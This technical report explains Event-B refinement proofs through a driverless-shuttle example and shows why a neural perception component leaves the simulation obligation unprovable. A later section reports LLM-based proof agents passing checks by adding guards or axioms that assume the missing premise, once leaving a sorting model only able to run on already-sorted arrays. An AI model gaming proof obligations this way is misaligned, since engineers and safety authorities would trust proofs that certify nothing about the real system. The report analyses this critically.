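# Event-B refinement proofs and learned perception: what they can certify about safety

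## What are Event-B, refinement and a learned perception component?

Event-B is a formal method for describing a system in mathematical notation so that engineers can prove claims about its behaviour. An engineer starts with a short, abstract description, proves that it is safe, and then adds detail in steps called refinements. Each step comes with formulas to prove, and once they are proved, the safety of the first description carries over to the more detailed one. Railway engineers have used Event-B and its predecessor for driverless trains and signalling. The method is harder to apply to vehicles that steer by camera, because at one of the steps the system must work out from an image where things are. The component that does this is usually a trained neural network, and nobody can write down how its output relates to the world.

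The French computer scientist Jean-Raymond Abrial (1938–2025) created Event-B. Bowen and Habrias (2026), in *Jean-Raymond Abrial*, also credit him with a decisive part in two earlier methods, the Z notation for writing specifications and the B method for developing programs from them. According to *The development and deployment of formal methods in the UK* (2020), Abrial laid the groundwork for Z, then returned to France and effectively started afresh with B. He later did the main work on tools for Event-B at ETH Zurich with Laurent Voisin and Stefan Hallerstede. Event-B users today work with Rodin, an open-source tool that generates the formulas that need proof, known as proof obligations, and helps users discharge (prove) them.

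B is a method for software. Event-B extended it in the mid-1990s to whole systems, including hardware, equipment and operating procedures, according to *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues, 2020). This extension matters for modelling a vehicle and an obstacle, because the obstacle is not part of any program.

Lecomte and colleagues work for ClearSy, the company behind the B tool Atelier B, so they are not neutral, but their figures give an idea of scale. For the driverless line 14 of the Paris metro, engineers wrote over 110,000 lines of B, which they translated into 86,000 lines of Ada code. They report that nobody had detected a bug in that software since the proof was finished, either in testing or in some twenty years of operation. Event-B was used for system-level proofs on New York's subway line 7 and on the new automatic lines in Paris. Lecomte and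 colleagues concede that neither B nor Event-B has spread much beyond railways, although Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2025), in *Adventures in FRET and Specification*, point to uses of Event-B in aerospace and medicine.

### Machines, events and invariants

An Event-B specification consists of contexts and machines. A context holds sets, constants, and axioms about them, all of which stay fixed. *An Introduction to the Event-B Modelling Method* (Hoang, 2013) defines a machine by its variables, whose values together make up the state, and its events, which change the state. Each event has a guard, a condition that must be true for the event to occur, and an action, which gives variables new values. An action can fix the new value exactly, as in x := x + 1, or leave a choice open, as in x :∈ {1, 2, 3}, after which x may be any of the three numbers. If several events have true guards at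 once, any one of them may occur next. A special event, the initialisation, sets the first state.

An invariant is a property that must hold in every state the machine can reach. Safety properties usually take this form, for example that two trains never occupy the same block of track or that a shuttle never touches an obstacle. The engineer proves an invariant by induction, showing that the initialisation makes it true and that no event can turn it from true to false.

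The running example in this report is a driverless shuttle that moves along a straight lane towards a stationary obstacle. The shuttle moves in steps of ten metres, and the variable d is the true distance to the obstacle in whole metres.

```
machine M0
  variable         d
  invariant        d ≥ 1
  initialisation   d becomes any whole number ≥ 1
  event advance    when  d > 10
                   then  d := d − 10
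  event halt       then  nothing changes
```

Suppose the obstacle is 34 metres away. The event advance can occur three times, taking d to 24, 14 and 4, and after that only halt is possible. Because d is a whole number, the guard d > 10 means d ≥ 11, so d − 10 is at least 1 and the invariant still holds after every advance. In the tightest case, d = 11, advance leaves the shuttle one metre short of the obstacle. If d could be 10.5, the guard would be true but advance would leave only half a metre, which breaks the invariant. The event halt cannot break the invariant because it changes nothing.

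Because halt has no guard, a shuttle that never moved would conform to M0. The invariant excludes collisions but doesn't require that anyone arrive.

### Refinement

M0 leaves out most of the detail of a real vehicle. The engineer adds detail by refinement, which means replacing M0 with a more concrete machine whose every step M0 allows. According to the Rodin Handbook's *Refinement* section, the concrete machine can have its own variables, but it can behave only in ways that correspond to the abstract machine's behaviour. This correspondence depends on the gluing invariant, which links the concrete machine's variables to the abstract machine's.

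Hoang's example is a system for managing courses at a club. The abstract machine has one variable for the set of open courses and another for the pairs of course and participant. The concrete machine replaces both with a single table that maps each open course to its set of participants. If course c1 is open with no participants and p1 and p2 attend c2, the table maps c1 to the empty set and c2 to {p1, p2}. Under the gluing invariant, the open courses are exactly those with an entry in the table, and each entry lists exactly the participants paired with that course in the abstract machine.

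The events change as well. The abstract event may open any number of courses up to a limit, while the concrete event opens one at a time. This is a valid refinement because the abstract event already allowed opening just one course. Refinement can remove choices but cannot add new ones. A concrete machine may also contain new events, provided that they don't change the abstract variables. In the abstract machine, such an event corresponds to skip, Event-B's name for the event that does nothing.

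Safety carries over to the concrete machine because each of its runs matches, through the gluing invariant, a run of the abstract machine, and no run of the abstract machine breaks its invariant. The engineer proves the match event by event, by discharging the proof obligations that Rodin generates for the refinement. Lecomte and colleagues describe a typical automatic train pilot, written in B, with 23,000 proof obligations, of which 83 per cent were proved automatically.

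In the club example, both sides of the gluing invariant are data in a computer. The programmer controls both, so they can make the table agree with the set of open courses. For a shuttle, however, one side is a distance in the street.

### The true distance and the reading

The guard of advance in M0 is d > 10, where d is the true distance. A controller has only a sensor reading of that distance, which can differ from the true value.

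Writers on control systems have long distinguished between these quantities. Butler's *Towards a Cookbook for Modelling and Refinement of Control Problems* (2009) separates a physical variable, such as the water level in a boiler, from the sensed variable that the controller stores. *Evaluation of a Modelling Cookbook*, by Yeganefard, Butler and Rezazadeh, traces Butler's approach to software engineer David Parnas's four-variable model. Mammar, Frappier and colleagues use a similar scheme for European railway signalling in *An Event-B Model of the Hybrid ERTMS/ETCS Level 3 Standard*. They write m for a quantity in the environment and i for the input the controller receives, and remark that "in a perfect world, we have m = i, but a sensor may fail."

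Specifications that distinguish a sensor reading from the world mostly begin by assuming that the two agree. There are decent reasons for this. The safety requirement concerns trains and obstacles, not memory cells, so it belongs in a machine that describes the world. Butler leaves sensors out of the abstract machine to keep attention on the problem before anyone designs a solution, then adds them by refinement. The simplest way to link a reading to the world at that point is to set them equal.

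Hoang's (2010) slides *Developing Control Systems in Event-B*, on trains passing through a station, are unusually open about the assumption. They list as a requirement on the environment that the sensors always reflect the physical components they measure. In the machine, this requirement becomes a set of invariants, one of which equates the blocks that the sensors report as occupied with the blocks that are occupied. The event in which a train enters the station updates the train's position and the sensor reading simultaneously. Hoang notes that the refinement is trivial with these invariants. This is because they already assume that the sensor readings are correct.

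Mammar and colleagues also assume accurate sensors. The case study they worked from assumed that the detectors on the track show its real state and that trains report their positions correctly. Under these assumptions, they proved that trains supervised by the system do not collide. They discharged all the proof obligations except those for one part of the standard that they found ambiguous.

The second machine for the shuttle follows Butler's pattern. It adds a reading e and a phase variable ph, which alternates between two values, sense and act, defined in a context.

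```
machine M1 refines M0
  variables          d, e, ph
  gluing invariant   ph = act  ⇒  e = d
  initialisation     d as in M0;  e any whole number;  ph := sense
  event sense        when  ph = sense
                     then  e := d,  ph := act
  event advance      when  ph = act  and  e > 10
                     then  d := d − 10,  ph := sense
  event halt         when  ph = act  and  e ≤ 10
                     then  ph := sense
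```

With the shuttle again at 34 metres, the event sense copies 34 into e and begins the act phase. Since e > 10, advance occurs, and d drops to 24 while e is still 34. The outdated reading does no harm because ph is back at sense, and neither advance nor halt can occur until a new reading replaces it. The gluing invariant is therefore conditional, requiring the reading and the distance to agree only when the shuttle is about to act.

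The event sense is new in M1 and leaves d unchanged, so it refines skip. In the act phase e equals d, so the guard e > 10 is equivalent to d > 10. M1 therefore moves the shuttle only when M0 could also move it, and so inherits the invariant d ≥ 1.

Butler's pattern also requires that the environment not change between sensing and acting. Butler ensures this by adding a guard to every environment event. In M1 this holds automatically, because the obstacle does not move and d changes only through advance. A pedestrian, who can move, would need more care. The whole argument depends on the assignment e := d, but M1 does not explain how the true distance gets into the computer's memory.

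### Two senses of "certify"

Discharging every proof obligation of M0 and M1 could make the shuttle "certified safe" in only one of the two senses of "certified".

In the first sense, certifying a property means proving it. Ter Beek, Chapman and colleagues explain in *Formal Methods in Industry* that such a proof shows that a system meets its specification, but covers the system only in as much detail as the engineers' description contains. For the shuttle, this means that no sequence of M1's events brings d below 1. This is a theorem about M1, and it is as reliable as the tool that checked it, which is very reliable but not perfect. In *BARReL*, Bergeron and Trélat (2026) present an example in which one interactive step leads the Atelier B prover to accept a contradictory assertion. To address this, they prove the obligations in Lean, a proof assistant that relies on a small trusted core.

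In the second sense, an authority certifies a system when it approves the system for use, following safety standards that call for many kinds of evidence, which can include proofs. Lecomte and colleagues report that several smart-card products in France, Germany and Spain went through security certification with proofs that their functional specifications complied with the security policy. They also say that developing software with B is not enough to meet SIL 4, the most demanding safety level for railways, because the hardware that runs the software can fail and the specification of the whole system has to be sound too.

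A system can be certified in one sense without being certified in the other. Its manufacturer could have a complete set of proofs but no permission to operate it, or permission based on years of testing but no proofs. What refinement proofs can certify is primarily a question about proof, and an authority needs the answer, along with much else, to decide whether to permit operation.

### What the network computes, and what has no formula

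A perception component takes raw sensor data and returns an estimate of something in the world. Event-B has already been used for systems that need one, such as the inspection rover that Farrell and colleagues specified in Event-B and other notations. The rover has a vision system that detects obstacles and a planner that computes routes around them. A proof that such a planner avoids every obstacle on its map applies to the obstacles on the ground only if the vision system has detected them correctly.

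In the shuttle, the sensor is a camera. An image is a long list of numbers, the brightness of each pixel in three colours, so a picture of a thousand by a thousand pixels amounts to three million numbers. A neural network turns this list into an estimate by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers, the weights, adds further constants, and applies some simple operation such as replacing negative results by zero. For a network with two layers the whole calculation is

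net(x) = W₂ · max(0, W₁x + b₁) + b₂,

where x is the image, W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, and b₁ and b₂ are lists of constants. Rounding the result gives a distance in whole metres. The weights come from training: engineers collect images for which they know the true distance, and a program adjusts the weights, over and over, until the estimates for those images are close to the known values. In the shuttle the weights then stay fixed.

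Once the weights and the rules of computer arithmetic are fixed, net is an exactly defined function, and the line above is its formula. A real network has more layers and perhaps many millions of weights, so its formula is too large to be useful to a human reader, but it is just as exact. The common claim that a neural network has no formula, or that nobody can specify what it does, is therefore wrong if taken literally. An engineer could even enter the weights as constants in an Event-B context and define net by axioms, though it would be hard to prove much about the result with Rodin's provers.

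The relation between images and the states of the world they show has no closed form. A state includes the distance to the obstacle, but also the light, the rain, the colour of the obstacle, the shadow of a tree and the dirt on the lens, so one distance can produce countless different images. Different distances can also produce the same image, because a small box nearby and a larger box of the same design further away can fill exactly the same pixels. If an image can arise at both 8 and 12 metres, no function of that image alone, trained or hand-written, can return the true distance in both cases.

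The laws of optics predict an image from a full description of the scene, but nobody can write down which scenes the shuttle will meet. The training images are a finite sample from the relation, and no formula covers the cases outside that sample.

Older sensors, such as laser rangefinders, also make small errors. A rangefinder times a pulse of light to the obstacle and back, and the distance is half the travel time multiplied by the speed of light. Because this relation is so simple, the manufacturer can state a tolerance around it, and a specification can take that tolerance into account. In a refinement study of a system that monitors a liquid tank, Schneider and colleagues put error margins on the sensor readings and examined how those margins affect the specification. Nobody has a similarly simple law for a camera and a network that could be used to set such a margin.

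When the network supplies the reading, the assignment e := d in the event *sense* becomes e := net(img), where img is the current camera image. The new right-hand side is as precise as the old one, but it doesn't contain d, and no formula in the machine connects img with d. If the obstacle is 8 metres away and the network returns 12, the guard e > 10 is true, *advance* occurs, and d becomes −2, which means the shuttle has driven into the obstacle. Every proof about M1 is still correct, but the real shuttle no longer behaves like M1, which raises the question of what those proofs certify about it.

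## Which proof obligations fail when a neural network replaces a specified step?

If the network's output replaces d in the event *sense*, one of the shuttle's proof obligations, called simulation, fails, and the others can be proved much as before. As the machine stands, the obligation's formula is false for every possible network, so a stronger prover would not help. Going through the obligations that M1 satisfies helps to show where the failing one comes from.

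### The obligations, and how M1 satisfies them

Hoang writes an obligation as a list of hypotheses, the sign ⊢, and a goal that must follow from them. In the list below, v stands for the abstract machine's variables and w for the concrete machine's. A prime marks a value after the event. I is the abstract invariant and J is the gluing invariant. The abstract event has guard G and action Q, and the concrete event has guard H and action R. The parameters x and y are values chosen when an event occurs. W is a witness, which matters only when a refinement drops a parameter or a variable.

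```
INV    I(v), G(x,v), Q(x,v,v′)               ⊢  I(v′)
FIS    I(v), G(x,v)                          ⊢  ∃v′ · Q(x,v,v′)
GRD    I(v), J(v,w), H(y,w), W               ⊢  G(x,v)
SIM    I(v), J(v,w), H(y,w), R(y,w,w′), W    ⊢  Q(x,v,v′)
WFIS   I(v), J(v,w), H(y,w), R(y,w,w′)       ⊢  ∃x · W
WD     wherever f(E) appears                 ⊢  f is a function, E ∈ dom(f)
```

INV is invariant preservation, the induction step from the state before an event to the state after it. For *advance* in M0 it reads d ≥ 1, d > 10 ⊢ d − 10 ≥ 1, which is true of whole numbers. A refinement must also preserve the gluing invariant J. In M1, *sense* sets ph to act and gives e the value of d, so the goal becomes d = d. The other two events set ph to sense, and J then holds because it applies only in the act phase. This last step needs a context axiom stating that sense and act are different values.

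GRD, guard strengthening, requires that the concrete event can occur only when the abstract event could. For *advance* in M1 the obligation is

d ≥ 1, ph = act ⇒ e = d, ph = act, e > 10 ⊢ d > 10.

The guard-strengthening obligation for *advance* holds because e equals d in the act phase. Its label is advance/grd1/GRD under the naming scheme in the Rodin User Manual's *Proof Obligation Names*, if the abstract guard is called grd1. M1's safety depends on the sensor at this point in the proof. The event *halt* has no guard in M0, so it needs no such proof. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024), which applies Event-B to self-driving cars, also includes invariant preservation and guard strengthening.

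The simulation obligation (SIM) requires that the abstract action be able to do whatever the concrete action does. M1 satisfies it because *advance* changes d exactly as in M0 and *sense* leaves d unchanged.

The remaining three obligations are easy for M1. FIS (feasibility) requires every action to have a possible result. It matters when an action leaves a choice open, as M1's initialisation does for e, where any whole number satisfies it. WFIS (witness feasibility) doesn't arise, because M1 drops nothing from M0. WD (well-definedness) requires every expression to have a value, which rules out dividing by zero or applying a function outside its domain. M1 has no expression that could fail this way.

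### Machine M2 and its failed obligation

The next machine puts the network into *sense*. Let f be the function that runs the network on an image and rounds the result to whole metres.

```
machine M2 refines M1
  constant         f, a total function from images to whole numbers
  variables        d, e, ph
  event sense      any   img
                   when  ph = sense  and  img is an image
                   then  e := f(img),  ph := act
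  events advance and halt as in M1
```

Most of the obligations still hold. Feasibility holds because the assignment e := f(img) is deterministic, and well-definedness holds because f has a value for every image. *Encoding Event-B Proof Rules in Prolog* (Engels, Gruteser and Leuschel, 2026) works through a well-definedness obligation for a Mars rover, where an invariant limits radiation(rover). The proof must show that radiation is a function and that the rover's position is in its domain, which takes five applications of simple rules. The proof would be the same if every radiation value on the map were wrong. Similarly, well-definedness in M2 establishes that each image has a reading but not that the reading is accurate.

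Simulation is different. M2 keeps the variable e, and according to the Rodin Handbook an event that changes a kept variable must change it in the same way as the abstract event. In M1 that change was e := d. The obligation is therefore

d ≥ 1, ph = sense, img is an image, e′ = f(img) ⊢ e′ = d,

or, more briefly, f(img) = d. No hypothesis connects img with d. The goal is also false, whatever f may be. For any given image f returns a single number, while d can be any whole number from 1 upwards, so there is always a distance at which the two differ.

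Suppose the shuttle is 10 metres from the obstacle and the network returns 15. Then e is 15, the guard e > 10 is true, and *advance* takes d to 0. In M1 the reading would have been 10 and only *halt* could have occurred. Rodin would still show *advance* as proved in M2, because its proof relies on the gluing invariant e = d, which M2 inherits from M1. *Sense* is the broken step because it no longer makes that invariant true.

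Writing the abstract event differently does not remove the problem. Suppose M1's *sense* had a parameter r, with guard r = d and action e := r. M2 has no r, so the engineer must supply a witness, a formula that fixes the value of r each time the concrete event occurs. There are three obvious candidates.

| Witness | Obligation that now requires f(img) = d |
|---|---|
| r = f(img) | guard strengthening |
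| r = d | simulation |
| r = d and r = f(img) | witness feasibility |

The first witness turns the abstract guard r = d into f(img) = d. The second satisfies the guard, but the two actions then assign different values. The third satisfies the guard and makes the actions agree, but a suitable r exists only if d = f(img). An engineer could also drop M1 and refine M0 directly, without the gluing invariant, but guard strengthening for *advance* then fails because e > 10 no longer implies d > 10.

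M2 allows any image to arrive at any distance, which makes the obligation on the network too strict. The engineer can correct this by adding a constant relation, cam, that pairs each distance with the images a camera could take there, and a guard on *sense* that requires the pair (d, img) to belong to cam. The obligation is then that f(img) = d only for the pairs in cam, which is no longer false by construction. But nobody can list the contents of cam, so Rodin has nothing from which to prove the obligation.

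### Three ways to write the network

M2 treats f as an uninterpreted constant function, meaning the context gives only its type. *pyeb* (Cataño, 2025) describes a Python tool that encodes functions this way and passes Event-B obligations to the solver Z3. In the binary search example, f is an array and the program's precondition is that it is sorted, which a user can check by reading through the actual array. The corresponding condition for the shuttle relates f to streets and weather, and reading the network's weights would not show whether it holds.

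This encoding takes almost no work. With it, Rodin can prove properties that do not depend on the accuracy of the readings, such as the fact that the shuttle always senses between two moves, but it cannot prove d ≥ 1. These proofs hold for any network, so they remain valid after retraining.

The opposite approach is to enter the full network as arithmetic, with constants for the weights and axioms for the layers. Event-B has only integers built in, so the engineer would have to scale the weights or add a theory of real numbers. Rodin could then, in principle, prove facts about the output, for example that f(img) stays below 11 for every image only slightly different from a given photograph.

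Each max(0, ·) operation in the network has two cases, depending on whether its input is positive, so a prover that splits cases may face 2ⁿ combinations for n such operations, or about 10⁹⁰ for 300 of them. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019) points out that the general problem is NP-complete even for simple networks and specifications. It proposes merging neurons to get a much smaller network, verifying that instead, and splitting some neurons again if the result is too coarse. Dedicated verifiers are better suited to this work than Rodin's provers. Even a complete proof about the arithmetic would not discharge M2's obligation, because d does not occur in the weights.

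A third encoding leaves out both the image and the function. It replaces them with a nondeterministic event limited by a perception contract, here an error of at most two metres:

```
event sense    when  ph = sense
               then  e :∈ d − 2 .. d + 2,  ph := act
```

This event covers every network that satisfies the contract. It does not refine M1, which permits no error, so the engineer has to weaken the abstract step or start again from M0. Starting from M0, the proof succeeds if *advance* requires e > 12, because the reading is at most two metres too high and d must therefore exceed 10. Rodin can handle this arithmetic easily. However, the machine no longer describes the particular network in the shuttle, so someone must show by other means that this network satisfies the contract.

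*Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024) describes a B specification of a train that reads signals with a camera. The specification replaces perception with events for correct detections, false positives and false negatives. For simulation, a program picks a random image that fits the train's position and the state of the signals, and passes it to a fine-tuned YOLOv8 object detector. The detector's answer determines what happens in the specification. This is a good way to explore how errors affect the rest of the system, but a proof of d ≥ 1 needs more than a list of the kinds of error. If the shuttle's *sense* could return any number, it could return 15 at 10 metres, which the contract excludes.

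### The axiom trap

A much quicker way to close the failed obligation is to assume it as an axiom. Hoang describes axioms as presumed properties of the sets and constants in a context. Rodin requires a proof that each axiom is well defined, but not that it is true.

The crudest approach, an axiom that f always returns the true distance, makes the model inconsistent. An axiom can mention the constant f but not the variable d, so an engineer who wants f(img) = d in M2 has to assume that f(img) = x for every image and every distance x. Rodin can then discharge the simulation obligation, but it can also derive f(img) = 1 and f(img) = 2, hence 1 = 2. Every formula follows from a contradiction, so the engineer could delete the guard of *advance* and still prove that the shuttle never touches the obstacle.

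A more careful engineer would assume that f(img) = x whenever the pair (x, img) belongs to the relation cam. This axiom is not contradictory by itself, and it is exactly the missing premise. Every obligation of M2 can then be discharged, so Rodin displays M2 as fully proved, just as it does M1, even if nobody has run the network on any image.

Adding facts later can still make the axioms contradictory. If some image p can arise at both 8 and 12 metres, as with the two boxes of the same design, then f(p) must equal both 8 and 12. An axiom with a tolerance of two metres is consistent with this case, because f(p) = 10 satisfies both conditions, but not with an image that can arise at both 8 and 20 metres.

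The danger is greater if the context also contains the full arithmetic of the network. Suppose the real network returns 15 for a picture that a camera could take at 10 metres. The arithmetic fixes f at 15 for that picture, but the contract axiom requires a value between 8 and 12. If cam pairs that picture with 10 metres, the axioms contradict each other and every obligation becomes provable. One misjudged image is enough to cause this, and finding it may require the same search that makes large networks hard to verify.

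Event-B can catch some errors in a contract when the contract is part of an action. If an engineer wrote the range the wrong way round, as d + 2 .. d − 2, the range would be empty and the feasibility obligation would fail. Event-B has no corresponding obligation for axioms.

Some axioms need no evidence, such as the one stating that sense and act are different values, which is only a choice of names. Assumptions about the world are unavoidable, but they can be stated openly. Hoang's slides on trains, for example, listed sensor accuracy as a requirement on the environment, where a reader could question it. A perception contract belongs in the same kind of list, with whatever evidence supports it. The proof status in Rodin cannot replace that evidence, because a discharged obligation looks the same whether its premises are definitions, measurements or guesses.

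### What refinement does not preserve

If the network always reports 0, the guard e > 10 is never true, so the shuttle never moves and d keeps its initial value. This machine does not refine M1, which requires accurate readings, but it refines M0, which allows the shuttle to stay still. Given the invariant that e is at most 10 in the act phase, guard strengthening for *advance* holds trivially because its hypotheses can never all be true.

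A contract written only for safety would also accept this network. Ruling out a collision only requires that the reading not be much higher than the true distance, so e ≤ d + 2 is enough for the proof. The other half of the contract, e ≥ d − 2, excludes a reading of 0 at 34 metres.

Freedom from deadlock is a separate matter. A machine is deadlocked when no event has a true guard. Suppose an engineer writes e < 10 instead of e ≤ 10 in M1's *halt*. At a reading of exactly 10 neither *advance* nor *halt* can occur, and since the phase is act, *sense* cannot occur either. The ordinary refinement obligations still hold, because the change only made a guard stronger. Hoang gives an additional obligation for this purpose:

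I(v) ⊢ (∃x₁ · G₁(x₁,v)) ∨ … ∨ (∃xₙ · Gₙ(xₙ,v)).

The invariant must imply that at least one event can occur. Engineers typically add this condition to the machine as a theorem. It would expose the mistake in *halt* but not the network that always reports 0, because *sense* and *halt* can alternate forever.

Event-B also has obligations to show that some events cannot go on forever. The engineer marks those events as convergent and supplies a variant, typically a natural number that each event must decrease. For *sense* in M1, the variant can be 1 in the sense phase and 0 in the act phase. This proves that the shuttle cannot spend all its time sensing, although it still might never move.

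In *Failure divergence refinement for Event-B*, Stock, Leuschel and Mashkoor (2025) propose a stricter kind of refinement that keeps more of the abstract behaviour. They compare the machines' sequences of events and the events each machine refuses afterwards. They also check for divergence, where newly added events can repeat in a loop without any abstract event occurring. Every sequence of events in the abstract machine then has a counterpart in the concrete one, under conditions that include finitely many states and, in the abstract machine, events with determinate results. Their implementation in ProB, a tool that explores the states of a machine, also requires a single initial state.

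The check found faults in a railway interlocking specification. A new event could occur indefinitely without changing anything, and the abstract description of the routes was too permissive. A larger example, a dialysis machine, had 16,968 concrete states and took about four seconds to check.

With the shuttle's starting distance fixed at 40 metres, M1 would fail the check because M0 allows both *advance* and *halt* at that distance, while M1, after sensing, allows only *advance*. The weakness is in M0. If the engineer gives its *halt* the guard d ≤ 10, M1 passes and the network that always reports 0 fails. Ordinary guard strengthening would then reject this network too, because e ≤ 10 does not imply d ≤ 10 when e is always 0. The stricter check is still needed to catch the faulty *halt* with e < 10, which ordinary refinement accepts even though the shuttle deadlocks at exactly 10 metres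 after three moves.

The tool cannot feasibly check this with real images, because it has to enumerate states and transitions. The contract encoding is much easier to check because it allows only five readings at each distance.

### How far automated proof has come

Much of the work of discharging proof obligations was automated before language models were used for it. In *An Automatically Verified Prototype of a Landing Gear System*, Cristiá and Rossi (2021) used a set theory solver to discharge all the obligations Rodin generated for an existing Event-B specification of an aircraft's landing gear. Engels and colleagues have since encoded over 600 Event-B proof rules in Prolog. Their prover can import obligations from Rodin and send finished proofs back, which provides an independent check, but its automatic search is still preliminary.

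Language models now write the machines as well, which is the larger change. *Event-B Agent* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that takes requirements in English, plans a series of refinements, writes the machines and repairs them when proofs fail. In tests with GPT-5 on 27 systems, which averaged 182 obligations each, the tool discharged 97.86 per cent of the obligations, compared with 89.20 per cent when GPT-5 wrote the machines and automatic provers did the proofs. By the paper's measure, 93.79 per cent of the requirements were both present in the machines and proved, against 68.96 per cent for the simpler method. An average run took 74 minutes.

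Refinement was harder. The agent discharged 92.56 per cent of the obligations specific to refinement, and 82.13 per cent on the nine most complex systems. When the agent had no guidance on how to repair a failed proof, its overall success rate dropped to 67.69 per cent.

Some of those repairs bear directly on M2. When a goal equates values from machines at different levels of refinement, one of the agent's rules suggests adding an axiom that implies the goal, "if suitable". The equation f(img) = d is a goal of much the same form. Repairs that change the specification and the proof together, which include adding axioms, made up 19 per cent of the successful ones. Wang and colleagues point out that the provers check every accepted repair and that the system replays all proofs after each change. These checks protect against invalid proofs but not against a false premise, since the test for accepting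 a repair is whether it discharges the obligation. ProB can check axioms for consistency, but a consistent axiom can still be false of the world.

A second paper from largely the same group, *Formal Model Construction Guided by Model-Based Proof Sketches* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), shows that this concern arises in practice. It examines Event-B Agent's model of a sorting algorithm, in which one event was supposed to move the smallest remaining element to the front of the unsorted part. The agent could not prove that the event kept the sorted part in order, so it added guards requiring the smallest element to be at the front already. In effect, the guards required the array to be already sorted, and the machine could deadlock on any other array.

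The same shortcut in M2 would be to add the guard f(img) = d to *sense*. Simulation would then follow immediately, and the machine would no longer include wrong readings. The shuttle could still produce them, because its software does not have d and so cannot test the guard.

The new system, ProGS, arranges the events in a tree of cases and checks that the branches below each case cover it completely, which guards against such deadlocks. Both systems ran on GPT-5.4 mini with the same 27 examples.

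| Measure | Event-B Agent | ProGS |
|---|---|---|
| Obligations discharged | 95.6% | 96.7% |
| Requirements proved | 94.1% | 90.3% |
| Agreement with expected sequences of events (0 to 1) | 0.487 | 0.697 |
| Obligations left open by automatic provers, before repair | 132 | 120 |
| The same, after repair | 71 | 38 |

Event-B Agent proved more of the requirements, but its machines behaved less like the intended systems. A much simpler agent that repaired machines without feedback from proofs also outscored Event-B Agent on expected behaviour, with 0.629. Proof rates alone are therefore a poor measure of whether an agent has specified the right system. The figures come from GPT-5 and a small version of GPT-5.4, so they probably understate what the strongest current language models could do.

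### Does cheaper proof help when a premise is missing?

M2's simulation obligation is false as it stands. Once cam is added, its truth depends on facts about cameras and streets that the machine does not contain. A perfect prover would report that the goal does not follow, perhaps giving 15 at 10 metres as a counterexample.

Easier proof does help with the work around that gap. An engineer can quickly try many contracts and see which are strong enough. For example, with a tolerance of two metres, the guard e > 12 is sufficient but e > 11 is not, because at 10 metres a reading of 12 would let the shuttle advance to 0. The engineer then knows how accurate the network has to be before anyone spends money on testing it. Automation can also discharge the routine obligations, leaving people to concentrate on the few that depend on the world.

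An agent may supply the missing premise itself, as an axiom or a guard, and report success. Fixing the context before the agent begins its repairs would reduce this risk. ProGS similarly keeps its constants, axioms and invariants fixed once it has written them, so that its checks stay consistent. Wang and colleagues report that the system therefore can't add useful lemmas, such as the fact that half of n lies between 0 and n, and that some true obligations stay open as a result. For a shuttle, that drawback seems acceptable, provided that a person rather than the agent decides what goes into the context. M2's simulation obligation would then still be open at the end of the run, and the engineer would know to look for evidence about the camera and the network.

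## What does the institution for Event-B guarantee?

Proof obligations are one way to give an Event-B machine its meaning. A second semantics describes the mathematical objects that make the machine's formulas true. It comes with a theorem, the satisfaction condition, under which truth carries over from one vocabulary to another. This theorem is much narrower than the guarantee the shuttle needs, which is that what is true of the specification stays true of the vehicle.

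### Why Event-B has a second semantics

In *Building Specifications in the Event-B Institution*, Farrell, Monahan and Power (2022) developed the new semantics because proof obligations were little help in assembling large specifications from parts or connecting Event-B to other formal languages.

The older B method let one machine draw on another through the keywords INCLUDES and USES, but Event-B dropped them. When Farrell and colleagues analysed a large collection of Event-B specifications, they found the same fragments repeated, much like copied code. In *An Institution for Event-B*, Farrell, Monahan and Power (2017) counted about eight Rodin plugins for modular specification built to fill this gap, but it is unclear whether an engineer could combine specifications written with different ones. Proof obligations don't resolve this, because at the end of a long refinement chain they are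 a long list of formulas from many machines and contexts, with no explicit mention of named events.

Researchers disagreed somewhat about how to connect Event-B to other languages. Stefan Hallerstede, who proposed the proof-obligation semantics, saw it as an advantage that the obligations don't tie a machine to a particular model of computation, since such a model could complicate a translation. Farrell and colleagues preferred to have a definite mathematical object on each side of the translation, which requires the other language to have an institution too. They expected the two approaches to complement each other.

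### Institutions and the satisfaction condition

Joseph Goguen and Rod Burstall introduced institutions in the 1980s as a general definition of a logic. Many results about specifications don't depend on which logic the specifications use, and the general definition makes it possible to prove them once for all logics. An institution has four parts:

- signatures, which are vocabularies, and signature morphisms, which map the symbols of one signature to symbols of the same kind in another;
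- a set of sentences for each signature, and a translation of sentences along each morphism;
- a collection of structures for each signature, and an operation that turns structures for the target of a morphism into structures for its source;
- a satisfaction relation, written M ⊨ φ, which holds when the sentence φ is true in the structure M.

Sentences travel forwards along a morphism σ from Σ to Σ′, because replacing each symbol by its image turns a Σ-sentence φ into a Σ′-sentence σ(φ). Structures travel backwards. A Σ′-structure M′ already interprets every symbol that σ maps to, so it can interpret the symbols of Σ as well, and whatever Σ has no symbol for drops out. The result is the reduct, M′|σ. The satisfaction condition requires that, for every choice of σ, φ and M′,

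M′ ⊨ σ(φ) ⟺ M′|σ ⊨ φ.

In ordinary logic, for example, let Σ have one constant, gap, and let Σ′ have two, d and e. Both also have the whole numbers and ≥. The morphism maps gap to d. If d = 34 and e = 12 in M′, then gap = 34 in the reduct, which omits e.

```
M′    ⊨  d ≥ 1       because d is 34 in M′
M′|σ  ⊨  gap ≥ 1     because gap is 34 in M′|σ
```

If d were 0, both sentences would be false, which the condition also allows. It requires only that the two agree.

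Some plausible logics fail this test. Suppose a logic had the sentence "everything has a name", true when each object in the structure has a constant that denotes it. In a structure with two objects and the constants a and b, one for each, the sentence is true. In the reduct to a vocabulary with only a, the second object remains but no constant denotes it, so the same sentence is false. In an institution, the truth of a sentence cannot depend on symbols it does not use.

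### The Event-B institution

Farrell and colleagues call their institution EVT and explain it with an example from Abrial's textbook. A bridge wide enough for one car connects an island to the mainland. In the first machine, n is the total number of cars on the island and the bridge, and the constant cap (which they call d) is the largest number allowed.

```
machine m0
  constant         cap, a natural number > 0
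  variable         n, a natural number
  invariant        n ≤ cap
  initialisation   n := 0
  event ML_out     when  n < cap   then  n := n + 1
  event ML_in      when  n > 0     then  n := n − 1
```

A car leaves the mainland in ML_out and returns in ML_in.

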